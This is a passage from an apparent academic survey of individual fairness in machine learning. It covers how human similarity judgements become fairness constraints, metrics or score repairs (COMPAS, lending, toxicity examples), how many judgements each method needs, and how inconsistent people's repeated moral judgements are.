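Jung and colleagues tried the framework with 43 undergraduates at a research university. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS records and said whether the system should treat the two equally. This question was simpler than the four-option one, so the study did not test constraints that run in only one direction. The students asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs, or about two-thirds.

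The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each student to predict new arrests among 5,829 defendants, of whom 46% were arrested again within two years. They set $\eta$ to zero, which required all of the student's pairs to stay within $\gamma$, and varied $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 1$ the constraints have no effect, and the best classifier misclassified 32% of defendants. The highest error under the constraints was 50%.

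The amount that error increased between these extremes differed greatly from student to student. For some, error rose in a straight line as $\gamma$ fell. This is the worst possible case, because it can be achieved by sometimes using the most accurate classifier and otherwise guessing. At $\gamma = 0.3$, a classifier on that line would have an error of about 45%. For other students, the classifier removed most of the unfairness with a small increase in error.

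Students who asked for more constraints tended to get less accurate classifiers, with a correlation of about 0.69 between the number of constraints and error at $\gamma = 0.3$. But among students who each chose about 16 constraints, error still varied by nearly eight percentage points. The number of constraints pairing a defendant who was arrested again with one who was not predicted error less well, with a correlation of 0.49, even though equal predictions must be wrong about one defendant in each such pair. Jung and colleagues conclude that the content of the constraints matters as well as their number, but they did not work out which kinds of pair made the difference.

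Jung and colleagues also combined all 1,432 constraints, as if the students were a single panel. This time they set $\gamma$ to zero and varied $\eta$, which let the algorithm choose which constraints to break. It reached the lowest unconstrained error while breaking the average constraint by only about 25%. They took this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty.

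The result is less reassuring than it sounds. If a classifier with the lowest possible error already satisfies three-quarters of the constraints, those constraints don't reduce accuracy because they don't change the classifier's decisions. The remaining quarter contains the pairs for which the students' views would have changed someone's treatment, and an $\eta$ large enough to restore full accuracy lets the system ignore those views.

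The students' constraints were somewhat related to group fairness. Stricter enforcement was associated with a smaller gap between African-American and white defendants in false positive rates, the share of people not arrested again who had been predicted to be. The association was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups.

The researchers measured all these results on the training data. Each student's 50 pairs involve at most 100 defendants, under 2% of the total. Nobody checked whether a classifier that satisfied a student's 50 answers also agreed with that student about new pairs, so the guarantee for unseen pairs remains untested on human answers. Jung and colleagues stress that the students were not people affected by COMPAS, and present the study as a template for work with those who are.

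Jung and colleagues anticipate the objection that biased judges will produce a biased classifier. In the published version, they answer that they regard fairness as subjective. If judges report their views truthfully, the classifier should be one they consider fair, and anyone who wants a more neutral standard should choose the judges differently. That answer works only if the classifier closely matches the judges' views, and a large $\eta$ weakens that match.

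### Fairness graphs

A researcher can change the classifier's input data instead of adding constraints to the classifier. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) draw a fairness graph that links people who are equally deserving. They replace each person's features with a shorter list of numbers, chosen so that linked people get similar numbers. Any standard classifier can use the new list.

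If closeness to linked people were the only aim, the new list might discard information that the classifier needs. The objective therefore has two parts. Writing $z_i$ for the new list of person $i$, it minimises

$$(1-\mu)\sum_{i,j}\|z_i - z_j\|^2\, W^X_{ij} \;+\; \mu \sum_{i,j}\|z_i - z_j\|^2\, W^F_{ij}.$$

In the first sum, $W^X_{ij}$ is large when two people's original features, excluding protected ones such as race, are very similar, so this sum keeps neighbours in the data together. In the second, $W^F_{ij}$ is 1 for linked pairs and 0 for all other pairs. The number $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the links count. An extra condition rules out the trivial solution of placing everybody at the same point.

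Lahoti and colleagues take each new number to be a weighted sum of the original features. The best weights are then the solutions $v$ of

$$X\left((1-\mu)L^X + \mu L^F\right)X^{\top} v = \lambda v$$

with the smallest values of $\lambda$. Here $X$ holds everyone's features, and $L^X$ and $L^F$ are matrices that encode the two sets of links. Each solution, an eigenvector, is a combination of features on which linked people, and neighbours in the data, differ as little as possible.

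For example, suppose a single link joins two university applicants whom a judge considers equally deserving, although one has a test score two points higher and a grade average one point lower. If only this link counts, the best single combination is the test score plus twice the grade average, because it gives both applicants the same value. The judgement therefore implies that one grade point is worth two test points, without the judge having to state that rate.

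Lahoti and colleagues don't ask anyone for distances, but their method still learns a metric. The Euclidean distance between two people's new lists is a Mahalanobis distance on their original features, with a matrix that keeps some combinations of features and ignores the rest. FACE, the estimator of Mukherjee and colleagues for groups of comparable people, produces the same kind of matrix. The method of Lahoti and colleagues also places no limit on decisions, since a classifier trained on the new lists can give great weight to a small difference that remains between two linked people.

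### Linking people of the same rank

Judges may find it hard to compare people from very different groups. Lahoti and colleagues give the example of academic hiring, where successful researchers in programming languages typically have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning. They rank each group separately and link people in the same part of their group's ranking, such as the top tenth of each field, so a recruiter never has to compare researchers across the two fields.

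This assumes that the groups are equally deserving overall. If one field had attracted much stronger candidates, the links would still equate its average researcher with the other field's. Lahoti and colleagues recognise this assumption and defend it as a way to counter past disadvantage. It builds into the graph a moral position that no judge of individual pairs endorsed.

They used same-rank links for COMPAS because they thought people could not fairly compare African-American defendants with others. They describe the COMPAS judgements as human, but the rankings came from the risk scores of Northpointe, the company behind the tool. They divided each group into risk bands separately, then linked African-American defendants to the other defendants in the same band. In these records, 55% of African-American defendants and 41% of the others were arrested again, so the links often joined people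 with different measured risks.

For their other real dataset, Crime and Communities, the judgements did come from people. The task is to predict which of 1,993 US neighbourhoods are violent. Lahoti and colleagues collected current and past residents' star ratings for safety from niche.com. They averaged the ratings for about 1,500 neighbourhoods and linked those with equal ratings. The residents rated places they knew, but did not compare pairs or say what treatment anyone deserved. Lahoti and colleagues warn that residents tend to see their own neighbourhood as safe, which may bias the graph in favour of African-American areas.

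The new representation was the only method to improve agreement with these links. In one measurement it reached a consistency of 68%, meaning that predictions for linked neighbourhoods differed by 0.32 on average. It also nearly equalised error rates between white-majority neighbourhoods and the others. It lost some accuracy because the ratings conflicted with the crime data, in which 35% of white-majority neighbourhoods and 86% of the rest were labelled violent. On COMPAS, the method did about as well as its rivals on accuracy and on consistency between linked people, but better on equality between groups.

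The method did best on artificial university admissions data in which one group had inflated test scores. There it beat the alternatives on both accuracy and consistency. In this experiment, a program supplied the similarity judgements. It predicted each applicant's success using a separate model for each group and labelled two applicants similar if their predictions fell in the same band. These judgements therefore agreed with the outcomes that the classifier had to predict, so following them could only help. Human judges who want to correct an unfair record will often disagree with its outcomes, as happened with the neighbourhood ratings.

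### Repairing the scores of an existing system

A lender that cannot retrain its classifier can adjust the classifier's scores instead. Shah studies this for a fixed pool of people, given a list of similar pairs and a tolerance for each pair, which is the most their scores may differ. For example, the list might pair A with B and C with D, each with a tolerance of 0.10. A and B's scores are already within 0.10 of each other, but C and D score 0.20 and 0.45, so only C and D need new scores. The smallest repair moves each by 0.075, to 0.275 and 0.375.

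To repair the scores in any pool, Shah computes two numbers for each person and takes their midpoint as that person's new score. For the first number, Shah takes everyone's score, adds the gap that the constraints permit between them and the person being rescored, and keeps the lowest result. For the second, Shah subtracts the permitted gap instead and keeps the highest result. This rule never moves a score further than the largest movement that the constraints make unavoidable, and it leaves a person's score unchanged if their part of the pool already complies.

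The repair changes scores only for applicants in the pool. If an applicant next month has the same file as C, the old system still gives her 0.20, while C now has 0.275. The repair has therefore given different scores to two applicants with identical files, which the original system did not do. A lender can prevent this only by recalculating the pool or by changing the rule that produces the scores.

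Shah also compares training methods on COMPAS data, using a numerical distance to select similar pairs. In one comparison, tightening the tolerances from 0.10 to 0.039 for African-American defendants and 0.063 for white defendants cut the violation rate from 22.1% to 3.4%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%. The distance used features that the judges' answers had not covered, so these results show how much accuracy is lost through enforcement but not whether people would approve of the result.

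A much cruder method did better on both counts. Shah moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that 0.9 became 0.54 and 0.1 became 0.46. Violations fell to zero, but the scores became much less informative. No score crossed the cut-off of 0.5, so every defendant got the same yes-or-no prediction as before and accuracy stayed at 68.1%. Constraints on scores therefore protect people only if the decision depends gradually on the score. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by constraining the probability of the decision itself.

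### Learning from complaints about live decisions

The methods so far collect answers before the system makes decisions, but another line of work has the system decide first and then learn from complaints. Gillen and colleagues model this as a series of rounds. In each round, a few people arrive and the system sets each person's probability of selection. A regulator then names every pair whose probabilities were too far apart, without saying by how much. The system should rarely break the regulator's limits, and it should have low regret, meaning that it loses little over time compared with the best policy that respects those limits.

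Because Gillen and colleagues assume a Mahalanobis distance, each complaint rules out some of the possible matrices. The number of rounds with a violation larger than $\epsilon$ therefore stays below a limit that does not grow with the total number of rounds. With $k$ people in a round and $d$ features, this limit is of the order of $k^2d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$. For four people, 20 features and $\epsilon = 0.05$, that expression is about 38,000, so the lender might still treat many people unfairly before it learned enough.

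Gillen and colleagues apply their constraints only within a round, so a lender may treat this month's applicant quite differently from a similar one last month. They want the system to improve without being tied to choices it made before it knew the regulator's views. They add that if the constraints applied across rounds, no algorithm could always keep both regret and violations low.

In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, by contrast, the auditor's distances need not obey the triangle inequality and may change from round to round. The auditor also needs to report only one violation per round, if any exist, rather than all of them.

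The method turns each complaint into extra training data. Suppose the auditor reports that the lender favoured A too much over C. The algorithm adds copies of A with the label "will default" and an equal number of copies of C with the label "will repay". An ordinary learning algorithm then reduces its errors by lowering A's probability and raising C's. The method needs at least $(k+1)/\epsilon$ copies of each, where $k$ is the number of applicants in a round and $\epsilon$ is how much looser the auditor's standard is than the one the best fair policy must meet. With four applicants and a margin of 0.1, that is 50 copies of each. Closing the gap between A and C by 0.01 then reduces the total error by the equivalent of half a mistake.

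If people arrive at random, averaging the policies from all rounds gives a rule that also works for new people. After $T$ rounds, the rule stays within a margin of the auditor's limits for all but a share of pairs, and both the margin and the share shrink like $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, both are about 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. This guarantee limits the share of pairs treated unfairly, while the guarantee from Jung and colleagues limits the average excess.

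The bounds in the general case are loose. If the lender chooses among 1,000 possible classifiers with the same 50 copies, the limit on the number of rounds with a violation is about $54\sqrt{6.9\,T}$. This exceeds $T$ for roughly the first 20,000 rounds, so the bound allows a violation in every one of them. It takes about two million rounds before the bound guarantees violations in at most a tenth of rounds.

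In 2022 the researchers corrected an error in their proof, and the limit on violations now also needs an assumption that the original version lacked. An unfair policy can be more accurate than any fair one, and the algorithm could then offset complaints with lower error elsewhere. The added assumption rules this out: over the rounds without complaints, some fair policy makes no more errors than the algorithm does. The researchers expect this to hold roughly when the auditor's views fit the prediction task or when applicants are similar from round to round. The assumption is least secure when fairness and accuracy conflict most, which is also when a regulator has most reason to intervene.

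### Several auditors and missing outcomes

Auditors will often disagree about a complaint. Bechavod and Roth (2023) let a majority decide, according to *Monotone Individual Fairness*. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) itself allows any rule under which an extra objection can never cancel a violation. This excludes rules such as reporting a violation only when exactly one auditor objects.

Any such rule behaves like a single auditor for each pair. Suppose three auditors would accept gaps of up to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 between two applicants. A majority objects whenever the gap exceeds 0.20, so the auditor with the middle limit decides. A different auditor may have the middle limit for another pair. The combined limits can then violate the triangle inequality, as they did for F, G and H, but the algorithm doesn't need the inequality to hold. The lender can also change the panel or the rule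 from one round to the next.

Another difficulty is that lenders see whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan, so a lender that wrongly refuses a group of applicants never sees evidence of its mistake. *Monotone Individual Fairness* shows that a system can still learn in this situation, but more slowly. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows like $T^{1/2}$ and the number of violations like $T^{3/4}$ when the lender sees every outcome. The rates are $T^{2/3}$ and $T^{5/6}$ when it sees outcomes only for people it approved. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would produce about 32,000 violations in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The algorithm can also accept more regret in exchange for fewer violations.

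The new method needs far less computation than earlier ones, which had to solve $T$ classification problems in every round. With full outcomes, the number of problems it solves per round depends mainly on how small a violation the auditors should detect, and does not grow in proportion to $T$.

These results are theoretical and assume that auditors report at least one violation whenever a round contains any. The number of pairs an auditor has to check grows from six with four applicants to 4,950 with 100.

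### People unlike any the judges saw

Judges who compare random pairs will seldom see an unusual applicant. Suppose 2% of a lender's applicants have returned to work after a long career break. Among 2,150 random pairs, the total in the students' study, about 84 would include one of these applicants and only about one pair would include two. The constraints would therefore place almost no limit on how the lender treats such people relative to one another.

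A fitted metric gives a distance for these applicants too. That distance may be wrong, for instance because the metric treats the break as a period of low income, but the lender can calculate it before making a decision, and an auditor can ask judges whether they agree with it. Without a metric, the classifier's form determines how it treats such applicants, and there is no standard to compare the result with. A list of judged pairs can be public, as Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be, but two people outside the list can't use it to find out whether they have grounds for complaint.

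Complaints about live decisions cover new kinds of applicant as soon as those applicants appear, but this protection begins only after the lender has treated someone unfairly and the auditor has noticed.

Skipping the metric also shifts the problem of choosing a formula from the metric to the classifier. Pair constraints can represent a judge who cares only whether an applicant earns at least 30,000 dollars, which a Mahalanobis distance on income cannot. She can ask for equal treatment of applicants who earn 31,000 and 60,000 dollars and impose no constraint between 29,000 and 31,000. But if approval probability is a linear function of income, the lender can treat the first pair equally only by ignoring income. The lender needs a more flexible classifier to follow her judgements, but such a classifier can also more easily satisfy the judged pairs while treating other similar people differently.

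The value of learning a metric depends on how many of the affected people the judges can see. If a foundation awards scholarships to some of 40 finalists, there are 780 pairs, and a panel could judge all of them. Fitting a metric to those judgements could only introduce errors. A bank that receives new applications every day can never show its judges more than a small fraction of the pairs. It has to extend their judgements to other people, and a metric at least makes explicit how it does so.

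## How many judgements are needed

Query efficiency measures how many answers a method needs to reach a stated accuracy and how hard those answers are to give. Difficulty matters because a researcher can replace hard questions with a larger number of easier ones. Ilvento, for example, uses thousands of triplet comparisons to avoid asking for a thousand numerical distances.

The number of judgements needed also depends on whether the goal is to recover the metric, guarantee that a classifier treats people fairly, or repair the scores of one fixed group. The number can differ a hundredfold between these goals, because recovering the metric requires learning distances even for pairs whose treatment nobody questions.

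### From 485,100 triplets to 200 answers

One hundred people form 4,950 pairs. Each person can also be the reference in 4,851 triplet questions, one for every pair among the other 99, for a total of 485,100 questions. The guarantee of Olson and colleagues assumes that judges answer a constant fraction of these questions. If that fraction is 10%, the judges must give about 48,500 answers.

Doubling the number of people from 100 to 200 halves the bound on the error in the matrix, but it produces about eight times as many triplets, so judges would have to answer about 394,000 of them. The bound also treats the number of features as fixed. A footnote extends the gradient descent results to a growing number of features, if the fourth power of that number is small compared with the number of people. For 20 features the fourth power is 160,000, so the guarantee is little help in deciding how many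 judgements to collect for a few hundred applicants.

Researchers have asked each judge for far fewer answers. Jung and colleagues showed each student 50 pairs, and Wang and colleagues had participants rate 200 defendants. Shah had ten annotators judge 500 pairs from each of two defendant populations, and another sixty people judge 200 score gaps each. If each person gave 200 answers, 48,500 triplets would take 243 judges, and the result would describe their pooled opinion rather than any one judge's metric.

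Most of those triplets would probably be redundant. With 20 features and three relevant combinations of them, the answers only have to determine about 60 numbers. Olson and colleagues do not prove that a smaller fraction of the triplets would be too few.

### Choosing the next question

In *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (2011), Jamieson and Nowak ask how few triplets must be judged to determine the answers to all the others. They treat each person as a point at an unknown position in a space with $d$ dimensions, one for each quality the judge considers. They prove that any method needs at least on the order of $dn \log n$ answers for $n$ people.

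The proof adds one person at a time and counts the ways that person could rank the others by closeness. A newcomer could rank four people in 24 orders, but only 18 are possible if everyone is a point on a flat map. With 99 people on the map, about 11.6 million orders are possible. Each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so finding the right order takes at least 24 answers. Without the map assumption, the minimum would be 519. Adding up the minimums under the map assumption for a group of 100 gives about 1,760 answers, or 0.4% of all the triplets. Sorting the group by distance from each person in turn, which doesn't use the map assumption, takes up to 56,600 answers.

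To get near the minimum, a researcher has to choose each question based on earlier answers. Before showing a judge a triplet, Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm checks, for each of the two possible replies, whether some arrangement of points fits both that reply and the earlier answers. If only one reply is possible, the algorithm skips the question. In simulations with up to 30 people and three dimensions, this took far fewer answers than sorting. Jamieson and Nowak conjectured that the number of answers needed grows no faster than $dn \log n$, but did not prove it.

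Random questions do much worse at this task. A few nearly tied comparisons, at least as many as there are dimensions, determine a newcomer's exact place, and a random sample has to include all of them. To have a 50% chance of doing so, the sample must contain at least 71% of the newcomer's comparisons in two dimensions and 79% in three. The number of random triplets needed for the whole group therefore grows with the cube of the number of people, as does the total number of triplets.

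Fairness rarely requires such precision. If two applicants are almost equally far from a third, putting them in the wrong order barely changes anyone's permitted treatment. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) shows that comparisons with a set of landmarks approximately determine all other comparisons as the landmarks fill the space. These landmarks play the same role as Ilvento's representatives. Jamieson and Nowak found that landmarks saved few judgements compared with sorting when every comparison had to be correct.

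Adding one person to a finished map takes far fewer judgements. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that everyone else's position is known and rank them by distance from the new person. For $n$ people in $d$ dimensions, this takes slightly more than $d \log n$ well-chosen answers on average. With 1,000 people and three dimensions, $d \log n$ is about 30, whereas ordinary sorting could take 8,977 answers. A lender could use this method for an applicant whose file contains something important that the recorded features omit.

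These counts assume correct answers. Jamieson and Nowak expect that tolerating errors would multiply them by another factor of about $\log n$. In *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) instead choose the triplet they expect to be most informative given the answers so far. Their method suits crowds that make mistakes, but Jamieson and Nowak point out that it offers little guidance on how many answers are needed.

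### What known features save

A lender already has its applicants' features, so only the weights are unknown, and there are no more of them for 10,000 applicants than for 100. Jain and colleagues show what this saves when the triplets are random and the answers noisy. With $p$ features, $d$ relevant combinations, $n$ people and $|S|$ answers, the fitted metric's average loss exceeds the best possible by at most the order of

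$$\sqrt{\frac{dp\,(\log p + \log^2 n)}{|S|}}.$$

The number of answers needed for a given loss therefore grows roughly in proportion to $dp$, and halving the excess loss takes four times as many answers. With 20 features, going from 100 applicants to 10,000 multiplies the number needed by less than four, although it multiplies the number of possible triplets by about a million. In simulations with 200 points, the number of answers needed to come within 10% of the best loss grew in proportion to both $d$ and $p$.

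The theorem shows how the number of judgements needed grows, but it can't be used to decide how many to collect. With 20 features and three relevant combinations, its constants imply that over 200 million triplets are needed to guarantee an average loss within 0.1 of the best. Recovering the weights is harder still. In the bound for that goal, the error in the matrix shrinks with the fourth root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many answers, compared with eight times as many under the bound of Olson and colleagues.

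Jain and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, having few relevant features reduces the number of judgements needed by no more than logarithmic factors. In their simulations, a method designed to discard irrelevant features did only slightly better when most features were irrelevant. The worst case in the proof has a quarter of the features relevant, so the reduction may be larger when only two or three out of 100 are. Otherwise, a researcher who records 100 features and hopes the method will find the important ones needs about as many judgements as if all 100 mattered.

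Tatli and colleagues extended this theory to nonlinear metrics in 2025. They limit the overall size of the metric's weights, because counting features no longer works for these metrics. They assume only that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and some triplets can be noisier than others.

### Shared metrics and close calls

When judges agree about similarity, pooling their answers can reduce the number of judgements each must make. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) ask each person which of two items they prefer. Their model assumes that everyone uses the same metric, but that each person has a different ideal item and prefers whatever is closer to it. With 20 features, the metric has 210 weights and each ideal item has 20 coordinates, so fitting one judge alone means estimating 230 numbers. Fitting 50 judges with a shared metric means estimating 1,210 numbers,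 or about 24 per judge.

Canal and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and on many people's colour preferences. For loans, judges would choose the better applicant, and the distances behind those choices may not be the right ones for deciding which applicants should be treated alike. The saving in judgements also disappears if the judges disagree about how similar applicants are.

Letting a judge say that a comparison is "too close to call" also saves effort. In Ilvento's relaxed model, the number of distance questions per representative no longer grows with the number of people, because the judge's precision limits how many groups she can tell apart and the researcher needs distances only for those groups. However, the estimates can be wrong in both directions and by larger amounts.

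Close comparisons also give little information per answer when answers are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the majority of 11 independent answers is right at least 95% of the time if the squared distances are 1 and 2. If they are 1 and 1.1, the same reliability takes about 1,100 answers.

### Checking a classifier

Showing that a classifier is fair on average can take far fewer answers than recovering a metric. Suppose judges say which randomly chosen pairs of people deserve equal treatment, and a researcher counts how often the classifier violates their answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 pairs are enough to estimate the overall violation rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the population. Estimating the rates for 1,000 candidate classifiers at once to the same precision takes about 2,120 pairs. With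 either sample size, a classifier that has a low overall violation rate could still often violate the judgements about a small group, because its members rarely appear in random pairs.

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, used a model to choose which pairs of online comments to show people. Each pair consisted of a comment and a version rewritten to mention a different demographic group. A fair toxicity classifier should usually treat the two alike, but annotators often objected to this when "You boys" became "You Hindus" in a remark about fishing, because the new version can sound mocking.

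The researchers built a pool of 100,000 such pairs. They made 42,500 by swapping words from lists, 42,500 with a model trained to rewrite mentions of groups, and 15,000 with the language model GPT-3. In a preliminary check, they showed each of 720 pairs to nine crowdworkers. For each method, at least 93% of the pairs had a majority of workers in favor of similar treatment.

Labelling the whole pool would have been too expensive, so Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the workers' answers. They collected answers in six rounds of 1,000 questions, choosing the pairs the classifier was least certain about and retraining it after each round. This produced 5,490 usable answers, one per pair. They then collected two more answers for each of 500 doubtful pairs that both the worker and the classifier had marked as deserving similar treatment. The majority of the three answers reversed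 the original label for 47% of these pairs.

Five people judged each of 500 random test pairs. By their judgements, 78.8% of the pairs deserved similar treatment, so a program that always predicted "similar" would have 78.8% accuracy. The trained classifier reached 81.1%, but identified only 28.6% of the pairs that did not deserve similar treatment. Lowering its cut-off raised that share to 46.6% and gave a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

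The human answers made little difference to the final toxicity detector. With ordinary training, the detector gave both comments the same label in 82.1% of the test pairs where the labels should match. Training on the full pool of pairs raised this to 96.5%. Removing the pairs that the similarity classifier rejected raised it to 97.4%, but this further gain is within the margin of error. Dorner and colleagues suggest that most of the pool was already sound, leaving little to filter out. After they added 10,000 deliberately bad pairs, filtering raised the detector's average balanced accuracy from 71.1% to 79.3%, although the unfiltered results varied widely between runs.

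The main results do not compare the adaptive choice with 5,490 randomly chosen pairs, so they can't show how many answers it saved. The reversed labels also suggest that the pairs on which a model's predictions are uncertain may often be ones on which people disagree, where a single answer is least reliable.

### Repairing the scores of one group

A lender that only wants to adjust the scores of a fixed group may need neither a metric nor a general rule. Shah proves how many judgements this adjustment takes for one constructed family of groups. The scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and only neighbours can count as similar. One possible standard counts the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and so on as similar, while another counts 2–3, 4–5 and so on. Neighbours differ in only one of two features, and that feature alternates along the line, so one pair from each set represents the rest of its set.

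The lender can identify the standard by repeatedly asking similarity questions about those two pairs. With the slope that Shah used to model the COMPAS similarity answers, 382 answers give 95% confidence, whether the group has five people or 5,000. The lender can then give both members of each protected pair their average score, which satisfies any tolerance. For five people and a tolerance of 0.05, this moves scores by 0.125, compared with 0.10 for the smallest possible repair. Shah proves that the movement is at most twice the minimum if the tolerance is no more than half the gap between neighbours. A lender that did not know which standard applied would have to satisfy both, which would move some scores by 0.40.

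Getting closer to the minimum requires tolerance answers, and the number needed grows with the square of the group's size. Neighbours in a group of $n$ are $1/(n-1)$ apart, so the tolerance is also small, and a researcher must estimate it to within a small fraction of its value. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Suppose respondents accept a gap equal to the tolerance half the time, and a gap 0.05 larger 27% of the time. Finding a repair within 10% of the minimum with 95% confidence then takes, on average, at least 430 answers for ten people and 52,000 for a hundred.

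Those 52,000 answers would achieve very little. In a group of 100, averaging changes each score by about 0.005, and the best repair changes scores by at least 0.0025. By using the best repair instead of averaging, the lender would reduce the change to each person's score by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

Another of Shah's theorems shows that, for any group whose protected pairs are known and share one tolerance, the number of tolerance answers needed grows like $k^2/(\alpha^2 r^2)$, where $r$ is the smallest possible repair, $\alpha$ is the permitted excess as a fraction of $r$, and $k$ is the number of tolerance-limited links in the chain of similar people that forces the repair. Applicants C and D, with scores of 0.20 and 0.45 and a tolerance of 0.10, need a repair of 0.075 and form a chain with one link. Under the same assumptions, the minimum is about 240 answers, and it stays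 the same if the lender adds hundreds of people whose scores already comply. The number of answers again grows quadratically with group size if the chain lengthens with the group, or if the necessary repair shrinks as it does in the constructed family.

The result about averaging is more fragile because it relies on each person belonging to at most one protected pair. If all neighbours in the group of five counted as similar, with a tolerance of 0.20, averaging would give everyone the same score and move some scores by 0.50, while the smallest repair would move no score by more than 0.10.

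Most groups also lack two pairs that can stand for all the others. Shah shows that it takes at least 33 answers on average, again at 95% confidence, to distinguish a pair that 60% of respondents call similar from one that 40% call similar. Repeating this for 4,950 pairs would take over 160,000 answers. The lender can skip a pair if its scores are still within the tolerance after the other pairs are repaired. A pair that was within the tolerance before the repair may fall outside it afterwards, because moving one person's score closer to a second person's can move it away from a third's.

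### What judges can supply

The 200-defendant survey took about 71 minutes on average, or 21 seconds per defendant. The table applies that rate to a group of 100. The rate is only a rough guide, because participants answered three questions about each defendant, but a triplet is one question about three people.

| Goal | Questions | Answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle every triplet | All triplets | 485,100 | 2,900 |
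| Settle every triplet | Sorting around each person | at most 56,600 | 330 |
| Settle every triplet, two dimensions | Best conceivable choice of triplets | at least 1,760 | 10 |
| Recover a Mahalanobis matrix | 10% of triplets, at random | 48,500 | 290 |
| Order people around one representative | Sorting | at most 566 | 3 |
| Estimate a classifier's violation rate to within 5 points | Random pairs | 738 | 4 |
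| Repair Shah's constructed group to within twice the minimum | Similarity | 382 | 2 |
| Repair the same group to within 10% of the minimum | Tolerance | at least 52,000 | 310 |

Collecting 48,500 answers from crowdworkers would cost about £2,100 at the survey's base fee of £8.50 for 200 defendants, or about $5,700 at the $20 an hour that Shah paid. Money is therefore not the main obstacle if crowdworkers are acceptable judges. Loan officers and doctors would cost much more, and no individual is likely to spend the seven working weeks needed to give all the answers.

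Judges can lose attention before they have made enough judgements. Nine of the survey's 29 participants failed its quality checks. Jamieson and Nowak cite research that found people consider triplet comparisons extremely tedious, and warn that long sessions could lead to wrong answers. Adaptive methods may make this worse, because they skip the questions whose answers are already clear and leave the judge with the difficult ones.

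For a metric with 20 features and three relevant combinations of them, a session of 200 answers provides only about three answers per unknown number. With five features, even an unrestricted matrix has 15 weights, so the same session provides about 13 answers per weight. A researcher who has one judge for one session may therefore do better to choose a few features with the judge first, although the metric won't include any features they leave out.

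## Judges who contradict themselves

Anyone who answers hundreds of comparisons will probably contradict herself somewhere. A loan judge could do so in at least five ways:

- A random slip: she misreads a file or presses the wrong key.
- A change over time: after fifty files, she decides that a short credit history matters less than she first thought.
- An order or anchoring effect: she judges a pair more generously after a run of weak applicants, or measures everyone against the first file she read.
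- An asymmetry: she finds a recent graduate very like an established customer, but the customer less like the graduate.
- A chain: she finds each applicant like the next, but the first quite unlike the last.

Slips, changes of mind and order effects lead a judge to give two different answers to the same question. Asymmetries and chains can remain even if she always answers the same question the same way.

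### How often people reverse their answers

Some of the most detailed evidence on repeated moral judgements concerns kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed online participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated patients.

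In the second study, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three repeated pairs with an obvious answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on three that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 answered every repeated pair the same way each time. These percentages understate how often people contradict themselves, because if someone chooses the same patient 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will conflict about 24% of the time.

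Careless slips probably explain little of this. When asked to confirm each choice, participants in the second study went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the divisive pairs. Reversals were most common when a participant's other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a participant may be indifferent. She has to pick someone, and can pick differently each time without changing her view. A loan judge who could ask for equal treatment would not face this problem.

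The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions matched for 79.6% of pairs when the models came from two sessions of the same person, and for 73.4% when they came from two different people. This small difference probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of one person used a single session each and so contained more estimation error. Even when an artificial judge followed a fixed rule perfectly, predictions from its single-session models matched for only 88.6% of pairs.

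*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person from different sessions also agreed less as the time between the sessions grew. This correlation was weak (−0.12), but if people had only made slips, the time between sessions would not have affected agreement, so some people's way of deciding did change.

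Keswani and colleagues found that the 147 participants with the steadiest answers and models relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Another 153, whose answers and models were both unsteady, kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. A model trained on an unsteady participant's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher than one trained on a steady participant's. The researchers could not tell whether the steady group's simpler rules reflected tiredness or settled opinions, because choices alone don't show why people made them.

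Interviews can reveal judges who contradict themselves. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes four participants who changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasoning. One first said that a patient's expected working hours should not count, but then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Averaging that participant's earlier and later answers would treat a reasoned change as noise.

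The participants in both kidney studies were laypeople with nothing at stake. They chose which patient to favour rather than judging how similar the patients were, so their reversal rates may not carry over to similarity questions. The researchers also shuffled the order of presentation, so a participant who tended to favour the patient on the left would count as unstable, and the reversal rates therefore mix order effects with changes of mind.

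### Asymmetry and the triangle inequality

A metric must give the same distance in both directions. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, tested whether people's similarity judgements are also symmetric. He chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. When asked which phrase they preferred, 66 of 69 students chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated how similar the first country in each pair was to the second, and each group saw the pairs in the opposite order. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

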